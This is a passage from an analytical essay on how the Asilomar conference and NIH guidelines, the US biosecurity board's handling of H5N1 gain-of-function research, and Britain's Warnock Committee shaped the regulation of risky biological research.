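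On the second day, a small panel under the microbiologist Richard Novick presented a long scheme for classifying experiments by hazard. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now called for ending the pause without such rules. The British biologist Sydney Brenner argued that researchers should engineer bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and several participants stayed up that night designing one.

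On the third evening a panel of lawyers frightened the scientists. One of the lawyers, Roger Dworkin, described how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and suggested in passing that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, the scientists became more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organising committee spent the night writing a statement. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly, by show of hands, for Brenner's proposal that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Just before lunch they adopted the whole statement with four or five votes against.

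The opponents included Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the final wording. Grace cites a later account, based on what Cohen and Boyer recalled, in which some participants were afraid to vote as they thought. The agreement may therefore have been weaker than it looked, and since Watson and Lederberg disliked the restrictions, a secret ballot might well have produced looser rules.

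The RAC held its first meeting the next day and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Berg's letter had already led the NIH to create the committee, so it would have existed without the conference. The conference gave it a set of rules that the leading people in the field had publicly accepted. Novick's panel had at most six members, but its scheme later became the RAC's template.

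### Matching the germ to the building

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk, and the rules followed it. Researchers could combine two kinds of containment.

The NIH defined four levels of physical containment, which depended on the building and its equipment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, researchers did some operations inside safety cabinets. At P3, air flowed into the whole laboratory from outside to keep germs from drifting out. At P4, researchers worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. These were large changes for some molecular biologists, who had been sucking up cultures of live bacteria and viruses by mouth through cotton-plugged glass tubes.

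Biological containment levels depended on the organism used. EK1 required K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the new DNA. For EK2 and EK3, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for instance by making it sensitive to sunlight and bile or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They also had to send the RAC data on how well it survived.

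The effects of the two kinds of protection multiply if they fail independently. If a better laboratory lets out a hundredth as many bacteria, and a weakened strain is a thousandth as likely to survive outside, the number of survivors falls by a factor of 100,000. A researcher with a weaker strain could therefore use a cheaper laboratory. Grace reports that the first weakened strains were hardier than their designers believed.

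Matching experiments to containment levels took a lot of guesswork. The Asilomar statement allowed researchers to copy frog DNA in a low-risk laboratory with the safest strain available. For DNA from mammals, and especially from apes and monkeys, it called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a strain with proven weaknesses, because those animals were more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. Once researchers knew exactly what a fragment did, they could handle it less strictly. The statement postponed some experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous germs or with genes for toxins.

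The RAC, which at first consisted of fourteen scientists, spent most of 1975 turning this into detailed guidelines. It could only advise, and Fredrickson made the final decision after taking its draft to a public meeting and sending questions back to the committee. According to the agency's announcement, NIH (1976), the guidelines applied from 23 June 1976 to its own laboratories and to everyone working under its grants and contracts.

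The NIH guidelines were not law, but a laboratory that ignored them risked its funding. Since the NIH paid for most of the research, that risk was usually enough to secure compliance. Universities had to run biosafety committees to check the work on site. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to regulations partly because they were easier to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in letting the agency that funded most of the research also police it.

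### The rules loosen

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment level for most experiments and exempting some entirely. It then changed the guidelines about every three months, nearly always to loosen restrictions.

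Berg's group had put experiments on the hazards first among the new committee's tasks, but the NIH published its plan for a programme of such experiments only in 1979, after the first big relaxation. The agency seems to have relied mainly on what specialists already knew about K-12. Two British scientists had presented some of this at Asilomar, reporting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but there was little time to digest it.

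Even so, relaxing the rules looks right. Two or three years without an accident would have been weak evidence against a rare disaster, but by 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant bacteria without any demonstrated harm. The Asilomar participants had also said that precautions should be strictest at the beginning.

### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

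In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting Harvard, but he reasonably asked at the hearings whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory somewhere unpopulated (quoted in Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The city council halted the riskier research for several months and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business.

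According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research, essentially under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed. This is striking because people with no research of their own to protect reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own.

Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone, and a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to cities. Scientists also had an interest in legislation. The NIH's own staff had drafted the first and mildest bill, mainly to override local rules. Berg later thought interest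 in a ban faded once people saw that the technology could make money.

Private companies could ignore the NIH guidelines unless they took federal money or worked somewhere with its own law, such as Cambridge, New York State or Maryland. From 1980 the NIH offered a formal scheme for voluntary compliance. Fifty-one companies had registered safety committees by 1983, and several asked for permission before growing large batches of bacteria to make insulin or growth hormone. Grace concludes that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, since they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply.

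Scheffler gives local government more credit. In 1982, while the biotechnology firm Biogen was negotiating for a larger plant, one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. The company's president took samples from the sewers and answered to city officials. Scheffler argues that companies came to like local rules because investors could fund a laboratory without fearing that the neighbours would suddenly shut it down. About ninety communities in the Boston area had such rules by 2024. This suggests that binding regulation would have harmed the industry less than the scientists of 1975 feared.

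### Gene therapy

The RAC changed as its original job shrank. In 1978 the NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members and required at least six to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Fredrickson had doubts about the lay members but later decided they helped calm the politics.

By 1990 the committee was considering experiments that put recombinant genes into patients. In 1996 the NIH proposed to abolish the committee and change how the agency oversaw gene therapy, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), but the committee was still meeting in March 1997. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual gene therapy trials and replaced it with a panel on emerging biotechnologies in general. The guidelines are still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding for recombinant DNA research, according to the University of Oregon's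 *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research* (2026).

### If Berg had said nothing

Without the letter of 1974, researchers would almost certainly have gone ahead with the experiments, since several groups were already planning them. They would probably have had some rules, because the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, already had guidelines for work with tumour viruses, and the Asilomar panel on animal viruses at first wanted to rely on those with a few exceptions. The people who had voted in New Hampshire would also have spoken up eventually. But the NIH would have had little reason to build a national system covering the whole technique within two years, and the broken promises over Lewis's viruses suggest that milder measures would have worked badly.

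Berg's group does well on the four questions. The matter was undecided, the group departed from the default course, and both the scientists and the NIH did what it asked. The pause lasted only seven months for most of the work, but the system of guidelines and biosafety committees that grew out of the letter is still in place half a century later. The RAC also has a good claim to having decisively steered the technology, since it worked out the rules and kept adapting them.

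Asilomar and the committee had a fairly small influence on the technology. They changed how scientists handled recombinant DNA and who made the rules, but had little effect on whether or when the technology arrived. By 1979 researchers had bacteria making human insulin. The clearest practical benefit was better laboratory safety in general, which both Berg and the geneticist George Church single out in Grace's study.

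The feared accident never happened, but Grace finds that the danger was close to non-existent, so the precautions don't explain its absence. It is harder to say whether they would have averted a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. Those procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation.

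It's also doubtful that Asilomar deserves credit for preventing a federal law, which Grace counts among its plausible effects, because the scientists had raised the alarm themselves. If Berg's group had kept quiet, Congress might not have held hearings in 1977. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was unwilling to say whether he regretted speaking up.

### The questions left out

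The most persistent criticism of Asilomar is that its scope was too narrow. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who sat on the Cambridge board, complained that the organisers considered only the hazards of experiments that scientists wanted to do. Commercial uses and deliberate misuse got little attention. The historian Susan Wright and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, have also criticised how scientists kept control of the subject. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote in an open letter to the conference that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". Participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

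Fredrickson admired the conference, but his account supports much of this. The scientists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them, and the lawyers' warnings made them more eager to agree among themselves. Krimsky also suggests that the organisers declined to publish one panel's disagreement at length because it might have encouraged others to take control. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists performed oversight more than they accepted it, by announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it. That seems a little unfair, since scientists stopped their experiments for seven months and then had to find P3 laboratories.

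Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore defended the narrow agenda. They told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because it stuck to scientific questions, and that the same method would not suit a dispute like the one over stem cells. They are probably right that a meeting of biologists could not have agreed on human genetic engineering in three and a half days. By their own argument, though, Asilomar is a poor model for any technology whose main problems are political or moral.

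More public participation might not have changed the outcome. The Cambridge board included no molecular biologists, yet its conclusions were close to the NIH's. The city had asked it about public health, and it decided that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were "beyond the scope of our charge". The question the board was given seems to have mattered more than who sat on it, so the critics' best point is about who set the agenda.

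That choice mattered once people wanted to use engineered organisms outside the laboratory. The 1976 guidelines prohibited deliberate release, and their P and EK levels were designed to keep organisms contained, which offers little help to someone who wants them to live in the open. At the fiftieth anniversary, the Caltech researcher John Marken told Greenfieldboyce (2025) about designs for bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks.

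Some of the anniversary judgments were harsh. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy in its approach to self-regulation rather than in its specific rules. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, and that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at the conference. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI and genomics, calls Asilomar a rhetorical success and a substantive failure, partly because most of its restrictions disappeared within a decade. That criticism of the restrictions is weak, since the participants had always meant to loosen them if the risks proved smaller than feared.

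Others still see it as a good precedent. In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that later troubles over research on dangerous pathogens make self-regulation look hopeless, but they take the first NIH guidelines as proof that it is feasible.

About 300 people went to a summit at Asilomar in February 2025. The organisers had invited many younger researchers, and campaigners and members of Indigenous communities also came. One scientist interviewed for Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) had come to think that researchers should not decide alone. The scientist also doubted that a meeting like the first one could happen again, because the tools are now cheap and people all over the world have them.

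## The US biosecurity board and research on dangerous pathogens

The biologists at Asilomar mostly worried that harmless bacteria might become dangerous. Some later experiments start with a virus that already kills people and make it spread more easily. In 2004 the US government chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on research that others could misuse. In late 2011 the board recommended leaving crucial details out of two papers on bird flu. It reversed itself in March 2012, and journals published both papers that year.

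The board delayed the papers and probably hastened new federal rules, but others made the biggest later decisions. The White House paused some research funding in 2014 before the board met to discuss it. The board probably had no part in the executive order of May 2025 or the policy of July 2026, which bans federal funding for some of this research.

### Accidents and recipes

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. Much of this work has nothing to do with disease. The controversy is about the small part that could make a germ more contagious or more deadly. Researchers usually do this to learn how the germ might evolve naturally, so that health officials can watch for those changes.

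Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. An experiment can be both gain-of-function and dual-use, in which case it carries two risks that need different remedies. A safer laboratory makes an altered virus less likely to escape, but it doesn't prevent the misuse of a published method, because anyone can read the method and publication can't be undone.

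Specialists disagree about how much the riskiest work has achieved. GAO, Congress's audit agency, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one of the experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 had.

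A biosecurity board has to weigh a benefit that experts dispute against a kind of disaster that may never have happened, whereas the MAUD Committee could at least calculate a critical mass.

### Twenty-five seats

The board grew out of a committee that met in 2002 and 2003 under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* describes the committee's task as reducing the threat of biological weapons without holding back biology.

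Under the board's 2024 charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair. Members serve for up to four years and come from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Nonvoting officials from at least eight departments and agencies also sit on the board. An earlier charter (NSABB, 2012) also required security clearances and reserved a seat for a member of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC).

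The board can only give advice. It can't stop an experiment, refuse a grant or forbid a journal to publish. An NIH employee calls or approves each of its meetings, approves the agenda and may adjourn the meeting. The NIH also funds much of the research the board discusses. The 2024 charter put the board's running costs at about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

Under its charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year. The NIH lists 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024, or about one and a half a year. The list leaves out at least one closed meeting, in March 2012, when the board changed its position on bird flu research.

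### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people, usually after contact with poultry, but does not spread easily between them. By 2011 two research groups had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread in humans. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo submitted his to *Nature*.

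The US government asked the board to review both papers that autumn. The board later explained in *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) that it had considered the results important. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and health officials needed to know that it could. But the papers also contained enough detail to help someone make such a virus, so the board recommended publishing the finding without the details. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that the board wanted only vetted experts to see the full data and methods.

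The compromise was sensible in principle. Both journals held the papers back, although the law didn't require them to. Their editors wanted the government to set up a way for scientists with a good reason to see the missing material. No such system existed, and creating one raised difficult legal questions, such as who would decide which scientists qualified. Without such a system, a government can persuade two editors to wait a few months, but it can't expect them to wait indefinitely.

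In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva on the papers. The two groups presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and the participants favoured full publication. The US government then asked the board to reconsider. It gave the members revised manuscripts, new information about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing.

### Publish or suppress

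The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific corrections.

The majority and minority disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought that it did not appear to, and that nobody could therefore quickly misuse it. They also expected the information to help health officials track dangerous changes in wild viruses, and worried that withholding it would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along a different path, and that existing surveillance could not spot a highly contagious strain before it had spread.

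On 12 April one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, sent the NIH a letter that was leaked to *Nature*. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said that scientists who did this kind of research and had an interest in the result had dominated the meeting, that the NIH had not invited several disinterested experts he had suggested, and that nobody working in front-line flu surveillance was there to say whether the data would help. He also called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. NIH officials had not responded when *Nature* published the story.

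Osterholm had been unhappy with the decision on Fouchier's paper, so his account of the meeting should be treated with some caution. But his complaint about the choices on offer is hard to dismiss. Officials had concluded that redaction was too difficult, so the board could vote only for full publication or none. Members who still preferred redaction had to pick a second choice. If three of the twelve who voted to publish were in that position, full publication was the first choice of only nine of the eighteen members. The vote does not show how many of the twelve preferred redaction, but the NSABB still called a secure way of sharing sensitive results "essential" in the same document.

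The narrower choice can't fully explain the votes. Members who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper voted to publish Kawaoka's, partly because he had used less virulent strains. New facts and clarifications probably also changed some minds. Most likely, Kawaoka's paper would have passed even if the missing option had been available, and its absence made the margin on Fouchier's look wider than it was.

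The board's first recommendation differed from what the authors and journals had planned. They followed it for a while, which delayed publication by a few months, but it had no lasting effect on the papers.

Its effect on government policy lasted longer. On 29 March, the first day of the board's meeting, the government issued a policy on dual-use research. Agencies would review projects that might make certain germs or toxins more harmful, and could require a plan to reduce the risk. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that the government could classify the research or end its funding if milder measures were not enough.

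The board had long argued that officials should look for such problems before an experiment rather than after its write-up. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, describe new funding requirements for H5N1 and 14 other agents as a direct response to the dispute. By then a voluntary moratorium on H5N1 work had ended. Such alarming experiments might have caused an outcry even without the board, but its advice to withhold the details made the outcry much harder for officials to ignore. The 2012 policy stayed in place, with later additions, for more than a decade.

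### The pause of 2014

In October 2014 the government stopped funding research that it expected to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more contagious or more harmful. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which coordinates science policy for the president, announced a review of the risks and benefits at the same time, on 16 October according to the NIH. The board met on 22 October, its first listed meeting in almost two years.

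The board therefore can't have recommended the pause at a meeting that year, unless it held another one that the NIH did not list. Its job was to advise on how to assess such experiments in future. In 2016 it proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for a small set of experiments that could produce a highly contagious and virulent germ with the potential to cause a pandemic. It thought only these experiments needed extra federal oversight.

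The White House issued guidance along similar lines in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own framework that December. A group of department reviewers would examine the riskiest proposals before the government funded them. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger. The framework's scope was close to the one the board had proposed, so this is probably the board's clearest success after 2012, although it helped decide only how the research would resume, not whether to stop it.

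The department's reviewers had very little to do. The NIH sent them four projects between 2018 and July 2025, while supporting 200 to 300 projects a year that involved agents and toxins on the government's dual-use list. Most of those would never have qualified for the department's review, but four is still a small number. Reason (2025) reported that the reviewers let almost everything proceed without modification. The department's figures, as the GAO gives them, suggest a stricter process. Researchers modified three of the projects or removed parts of them, and the government did not fund the fourth.

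The low number might also mean that the framework discouraged risky proposals. An NIH committee decided which projects needed the department's review, and it could let researchers remove the part of a project that triggered the review. Some may have dropped an experiment to avoid it. But this meant that the NIH, which wanted to fund the research, also decided whether anyone else would review it. Erwin Chargaff saw much the same conflict of interest in the NIH's rules of 1976.

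### Three years of advice, undone in a day

COVID-19 interrupted the board's work because its members had to spend their time responding to it. In February 2022 the board met for the first time in two years. It was starting a review of the dual-use policies and the rules for research on potential pandemic pathogens, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2022). Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether a fixed list of germs and experiments was still a good way to identify dangerous research. The board published its proposals in March 2023.

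In May 2024, the White House issued a new policy that combined the two sets of rules. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*, quoting a newspaper report, says the policy followed "years of deliberations by an expert panel". It required special review for more studies, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) says it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

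The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that nobody could be sure which rules applied in the meantime. The NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" within days of the order, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*, and suspended funding for existing projects in June. The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

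The board probably had nothing to do with either the order or the new policy. The last meeting the NIH lists took place on 21 November 2024, more than five months before the order. In September 2026 the NIH's page still showed a charter due to expire that April unless renewed. The page listed five voting members for up to 25 seats. A quorum is a majority of the appointed members, so three of them could still have held a vote. It isn't clear whether the former members' terms had run out or officials had removed them, as they did on some other federal panels.

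The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) does not mention the board and gives part of its work to another group. The board's most recent task was to advise on AI models and other computer tools that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Under the new policy, the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor AI in biology. Officials may have consulted individual board members privately or read the 2023 report, but there is no public sign that they asked the board for advice. The board still has a basis in law, so an administration that wanted its opinion could appoint new members and call a meeting.

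### The review body of 2026

The 2026 policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". To fall under the ban, research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven results, such as making a germ more harmful, helping it spread or reviving an extinct one. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance by overwhelming hospitals or damaging agriculture. Previous rules relied more on lists of specific germs.

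A second category covers research that could produce one of these results. Before the government can fund it, the researcher and a committee at the researcher's institution must assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for preventing the dangerous results. An independent body must then review the proposal to make sure it does not fall under the ban.

The body should finish each review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in urgent cases. It then makes a recommendation but has no formal veto, and the agency that would fund the research decides. Still, a negative recommendation could be hard to ignore, because the body would be telling the agency that the project probably breaks the ban. The NSABB could give its opinion on H5N1 only because officials had asked for it, whereas the new body's review is a required step before agencies can fund this category of research.

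The policy also partly fixes the weakness in the 2017 framework. Researchers applying for federal money have to state in writing whether their work might be dangerous, and each year the new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which they answer no. The body will publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations.

It is less clear how independent the body will be. The agencies that fund the research created it, and its members will include both government officials and outside experts. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the policy doesn't specify how long they serve or what protects them from dismissal. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the HHS office ASPR, says the body will evaluate research "rigorously and impartially". Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created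 a stronger board that could approve federal funding as well as review it.

The definitions are vague, so the people who apply them will have a lot of influence. Lipsitch supports tighter controls, but he said in a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) worried more that it would be too restrictive. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an ASM officer argued for funding safe facilities and training rather than prohibiting research that could help prevent or treat illness. The new body could reassure both sides by publishing clear reasons for its first few decisions, though it will have to leave out anything that might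 help someone make a weapon.

The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body, but it is unclear whether they have. On 24 November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's page of regulatory news for its researchers, still described potentially dangerous projects as paused until the NIH set out its own requirements, and did not mention the review body.

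## The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit on embryo research

Since 1990 it has been a crime in Britain to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament took that limit from a sixteen-member committee that the government appointed in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The limit was still law in December 2026, whereas the American biosecurity board's advice on bird flu lasted a few months.

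The Warnock Committee is one of the best candidates for a committee that set a lasting limit on a technology, but for about 26 years nobody could grow human embryos in the lab beyond the 14 days it allowed. The committee also wasn't the first to propose 14 days. Its larger effect was probably to help keep embryo research legal when many members of Parliament wanted to ban it.

### After the first test-tube baby

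Doctors performing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) fertilise an egg outside the body and then transfer the embryo to a woman's womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. IVF also gave scientists human embryos that would never reach a womb, and no law covered what scientists could do with them.

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs what happened next from government files released in 2016. People celebrated the birth around the world, but many also worried about secret experiments. The anti-abortion movement was growing, and some of its supporters saw new rules on IVF as a chance to overturn the Abortion Act of 1967.

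The government asked the committee to consider "what policies and safeguards should be applied", the minister responsible told Parliament (Hansard, 1984). The members included doctors and lawyers. In a later article for the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, Warnock wrote that they had no precedents to guide them. She gave much of the credit to Anne McLaren, the committee's leading biologist, and Jeremy Metters, a civil servant with scientific training.

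Nearly 300 organisations and individuals in the field sent evidence to the committee, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) examined 97 submissions from organisations that addressed embryo research. She counted 33 in favour and 36 against, and could not classify the other 28. The Catholic bishops argued that a new human being exists from conception. The Royal College of General Practitioners objected that an embryo cannot consent. The University of Birmingham expected research to help women who had miscarried.

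The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis thought an embryo's value might rise gradually between conception and birth, so research could be acceptable at the very beginning. Hammond-Browning found no other submission that expressed this view so clearly, but the committee's majority ended up close to it, so the committee was evidently not just counting opinions.

### Why 14 days

About two weeks after fertilisation, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo. The embryo's cells then begin to form the three layers from which the body develops. An embryo can split into twins or merge with another embryo only until this point, so the streak is the first sign of how many individuals there will be. The streak also appears before any nervous system, which mattered to some of the groups that gave evidence.

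The committee set the limit in days because that was easier to enforce than a limit based on the streak alone, which would have required an inspector to know exactly when the streak appeared in each embryo. Warnock's explanation, quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), was that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". The committee also wanted a precise limit to calm the public. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates this research, the law now requires scientists to stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

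Several bodies had proposed a 14-day limit before Warnock's committee reported. An American government ethics board did so in 1979, when, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, 14 days seemed like more than enough time because embryos were so hard to keep alive. Britain's Medical Research Council and the British Medical Association had also published guidelines with this limit. Some of the groups that gave evidence to the committee recommended those guidelines, while two Scottish medical bodies suggested 21 days.

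Fifteen of the sixteen members met on 9 November 1983 and spent the whole day discussing whether to allow experiments on embryos. Franklin credits Warnock and McLaren with turning the details of embryology into a limit that most members could accept. She notes that other biological facts could have supported a different limit. Nobody has found the discussion paper McLaren wrote for that meeting, so it is hard to tell how much she contributed to the agreement.

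### Seven dissenters

All sixteen members agreed that the embryo should have some protection in law, but seven dissented over research. Three wanted to ban all embryo research because they thought it "wrong to create something with the potential for becoming a human person" and then deliberately destroy it. The other four objected to creating embryos specifically for research, which the majority was willing to allow.

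The argument from potential is a serious problem for a limit based on the primitive streak. The philosopher John Harris, who did not share the dissenters' opposition to research, pointed out that an embryo has as much potential before the streak appears as after. The streak only adds information about how many people might develop. Harris seems right that nothing of great moral importance has to happen on the fourteenth day. But a legal limit can be useful without marking a sharp moral change, just as countries need a voting age even though nobody becomes wise enough to vote overnight.

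The committee avoided saying when life begins to matter morally and went directly to "how it is right to treat the human embryo". Harris called this an evasion. Warnock replied to such criticism in 1986 that the committee's job was to advise ministers on possible laws, not to "utter and publish morally profound propositions". Hammond-Browning defends the omission on practical grounds, arguing that the members would never have agreed on an answer and that giving the embryo either full moral status or none would have called the abortion law into question. Because the committee left the question open, people with different views of the embryo could support the same rules.

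### Six years from report to law

The government published the report on 18 July 1984. The committee recommended that scientists be required to get a licence from a new public authority before handling human embryos, that unlicensed use be a crime, and that no embryo used in research be transferred to a woman.

The government invited comments, which was unusual. Of the 101 responses on embryo research, 49 clearly disagreed with the recommendations and 35 agreed. Even some supporters of research disliked the 14-day limit. A committee of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists wanted ministers to supervise the limit instead of fixing it in law. The British Humanist Society wanted no limit, arguing that one within what scientists could already do would obstruct legitimate research, and that one beyond it would be irrelevant for now and might cause trouble later.

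In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would have banned experiments on IVF embryos. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, had introduced it without government backing. Such bills get very little time for debate, and opponents used up enough of it to stop this one from becoming law. The vote, only seven months after the Warnock report, suggests that the report alone had not persuaded Parliament to allow research.

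The defeat alarmed scientists, who began to campaign more actively. McLaren and a colleague published a commentary on Powell's bill in *Nature* that March, and a new group called Progress worked to win public support. According to the sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history Hammond-Browning draws on, supporters had said little about genetic disease in the early debates but later often made it their main subject, because IVF might allow parents to avoid passing on an inherited condition. Scientists also became more united, while divisions grew among their religious opponents.

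Opinion moved in both directions. The Royal College of General Practitioners dropped its opposition and looked to the proposed licensing authority to handle the ethical questions. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had accepted research that might benefit the embryo being studied, but after reading the report they opposed all embryo research.

In 1990 the government gave members of Parliament a free vote between a clause that banned embryo research and one that allowed it under licence, and they chose to allow it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created the HFEA and made it a crime to keep an embryo beyond the 14-day limit. American laboratories that broke the early rules on recombinant DNA risked losing their grants rather than prosecution.

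### The committee's share and Parliament's

Parliament decided to let embryo research continue, and it could easily have decided otherwise. The committee contributed most of the law's content, including the licences, the regulator, the criminal penalties and the 14-day limit.

According to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, an American ethics board proposed the same limit five years before Warnock's committee did, and a second American panel supported it in 1994. But the United States did not pass a comparable national law, and Franklin describes its legislation as a patchwork of state rules. A committee's recommendation was not enough by itself, and Britain also had a government willing to draft a bill and scientists who spent five years campaigning for it.

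The committee probably made that campaign easier. It gave scientists a definite alternative to a ban, with outside supervision and a point at which they would have to stop. Politicians uneasy about embryo research could vote for that more comfortably than for leaving scientists to police themselves. McLaren and Warnock also kept making the case to Parliament after the committee had finished. Without the committee, Britain might instead have banned the research in the late 1980s or carried on with the medical profession's voluntary guidelines.

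The committee therefore passes the four tests, though more clearly for the licensing system than for the 14-day limit. The law was unsettled when the committee met, and its recommendations went well beyond the voluntary guidelines. Parliament followed them closely, if slowly. A later parliamentary review found the report's foundations "still sound", according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*. Parliament kept the limit when it amended the Act in 2008.

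### A limit nobody could reach

A rule's long survival is less impressive if it restricts nobody. When the committee chose 14 days, scientists could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only a few days. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the limit therefore had little if any effect on what scientists did. She suggests it may have been "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

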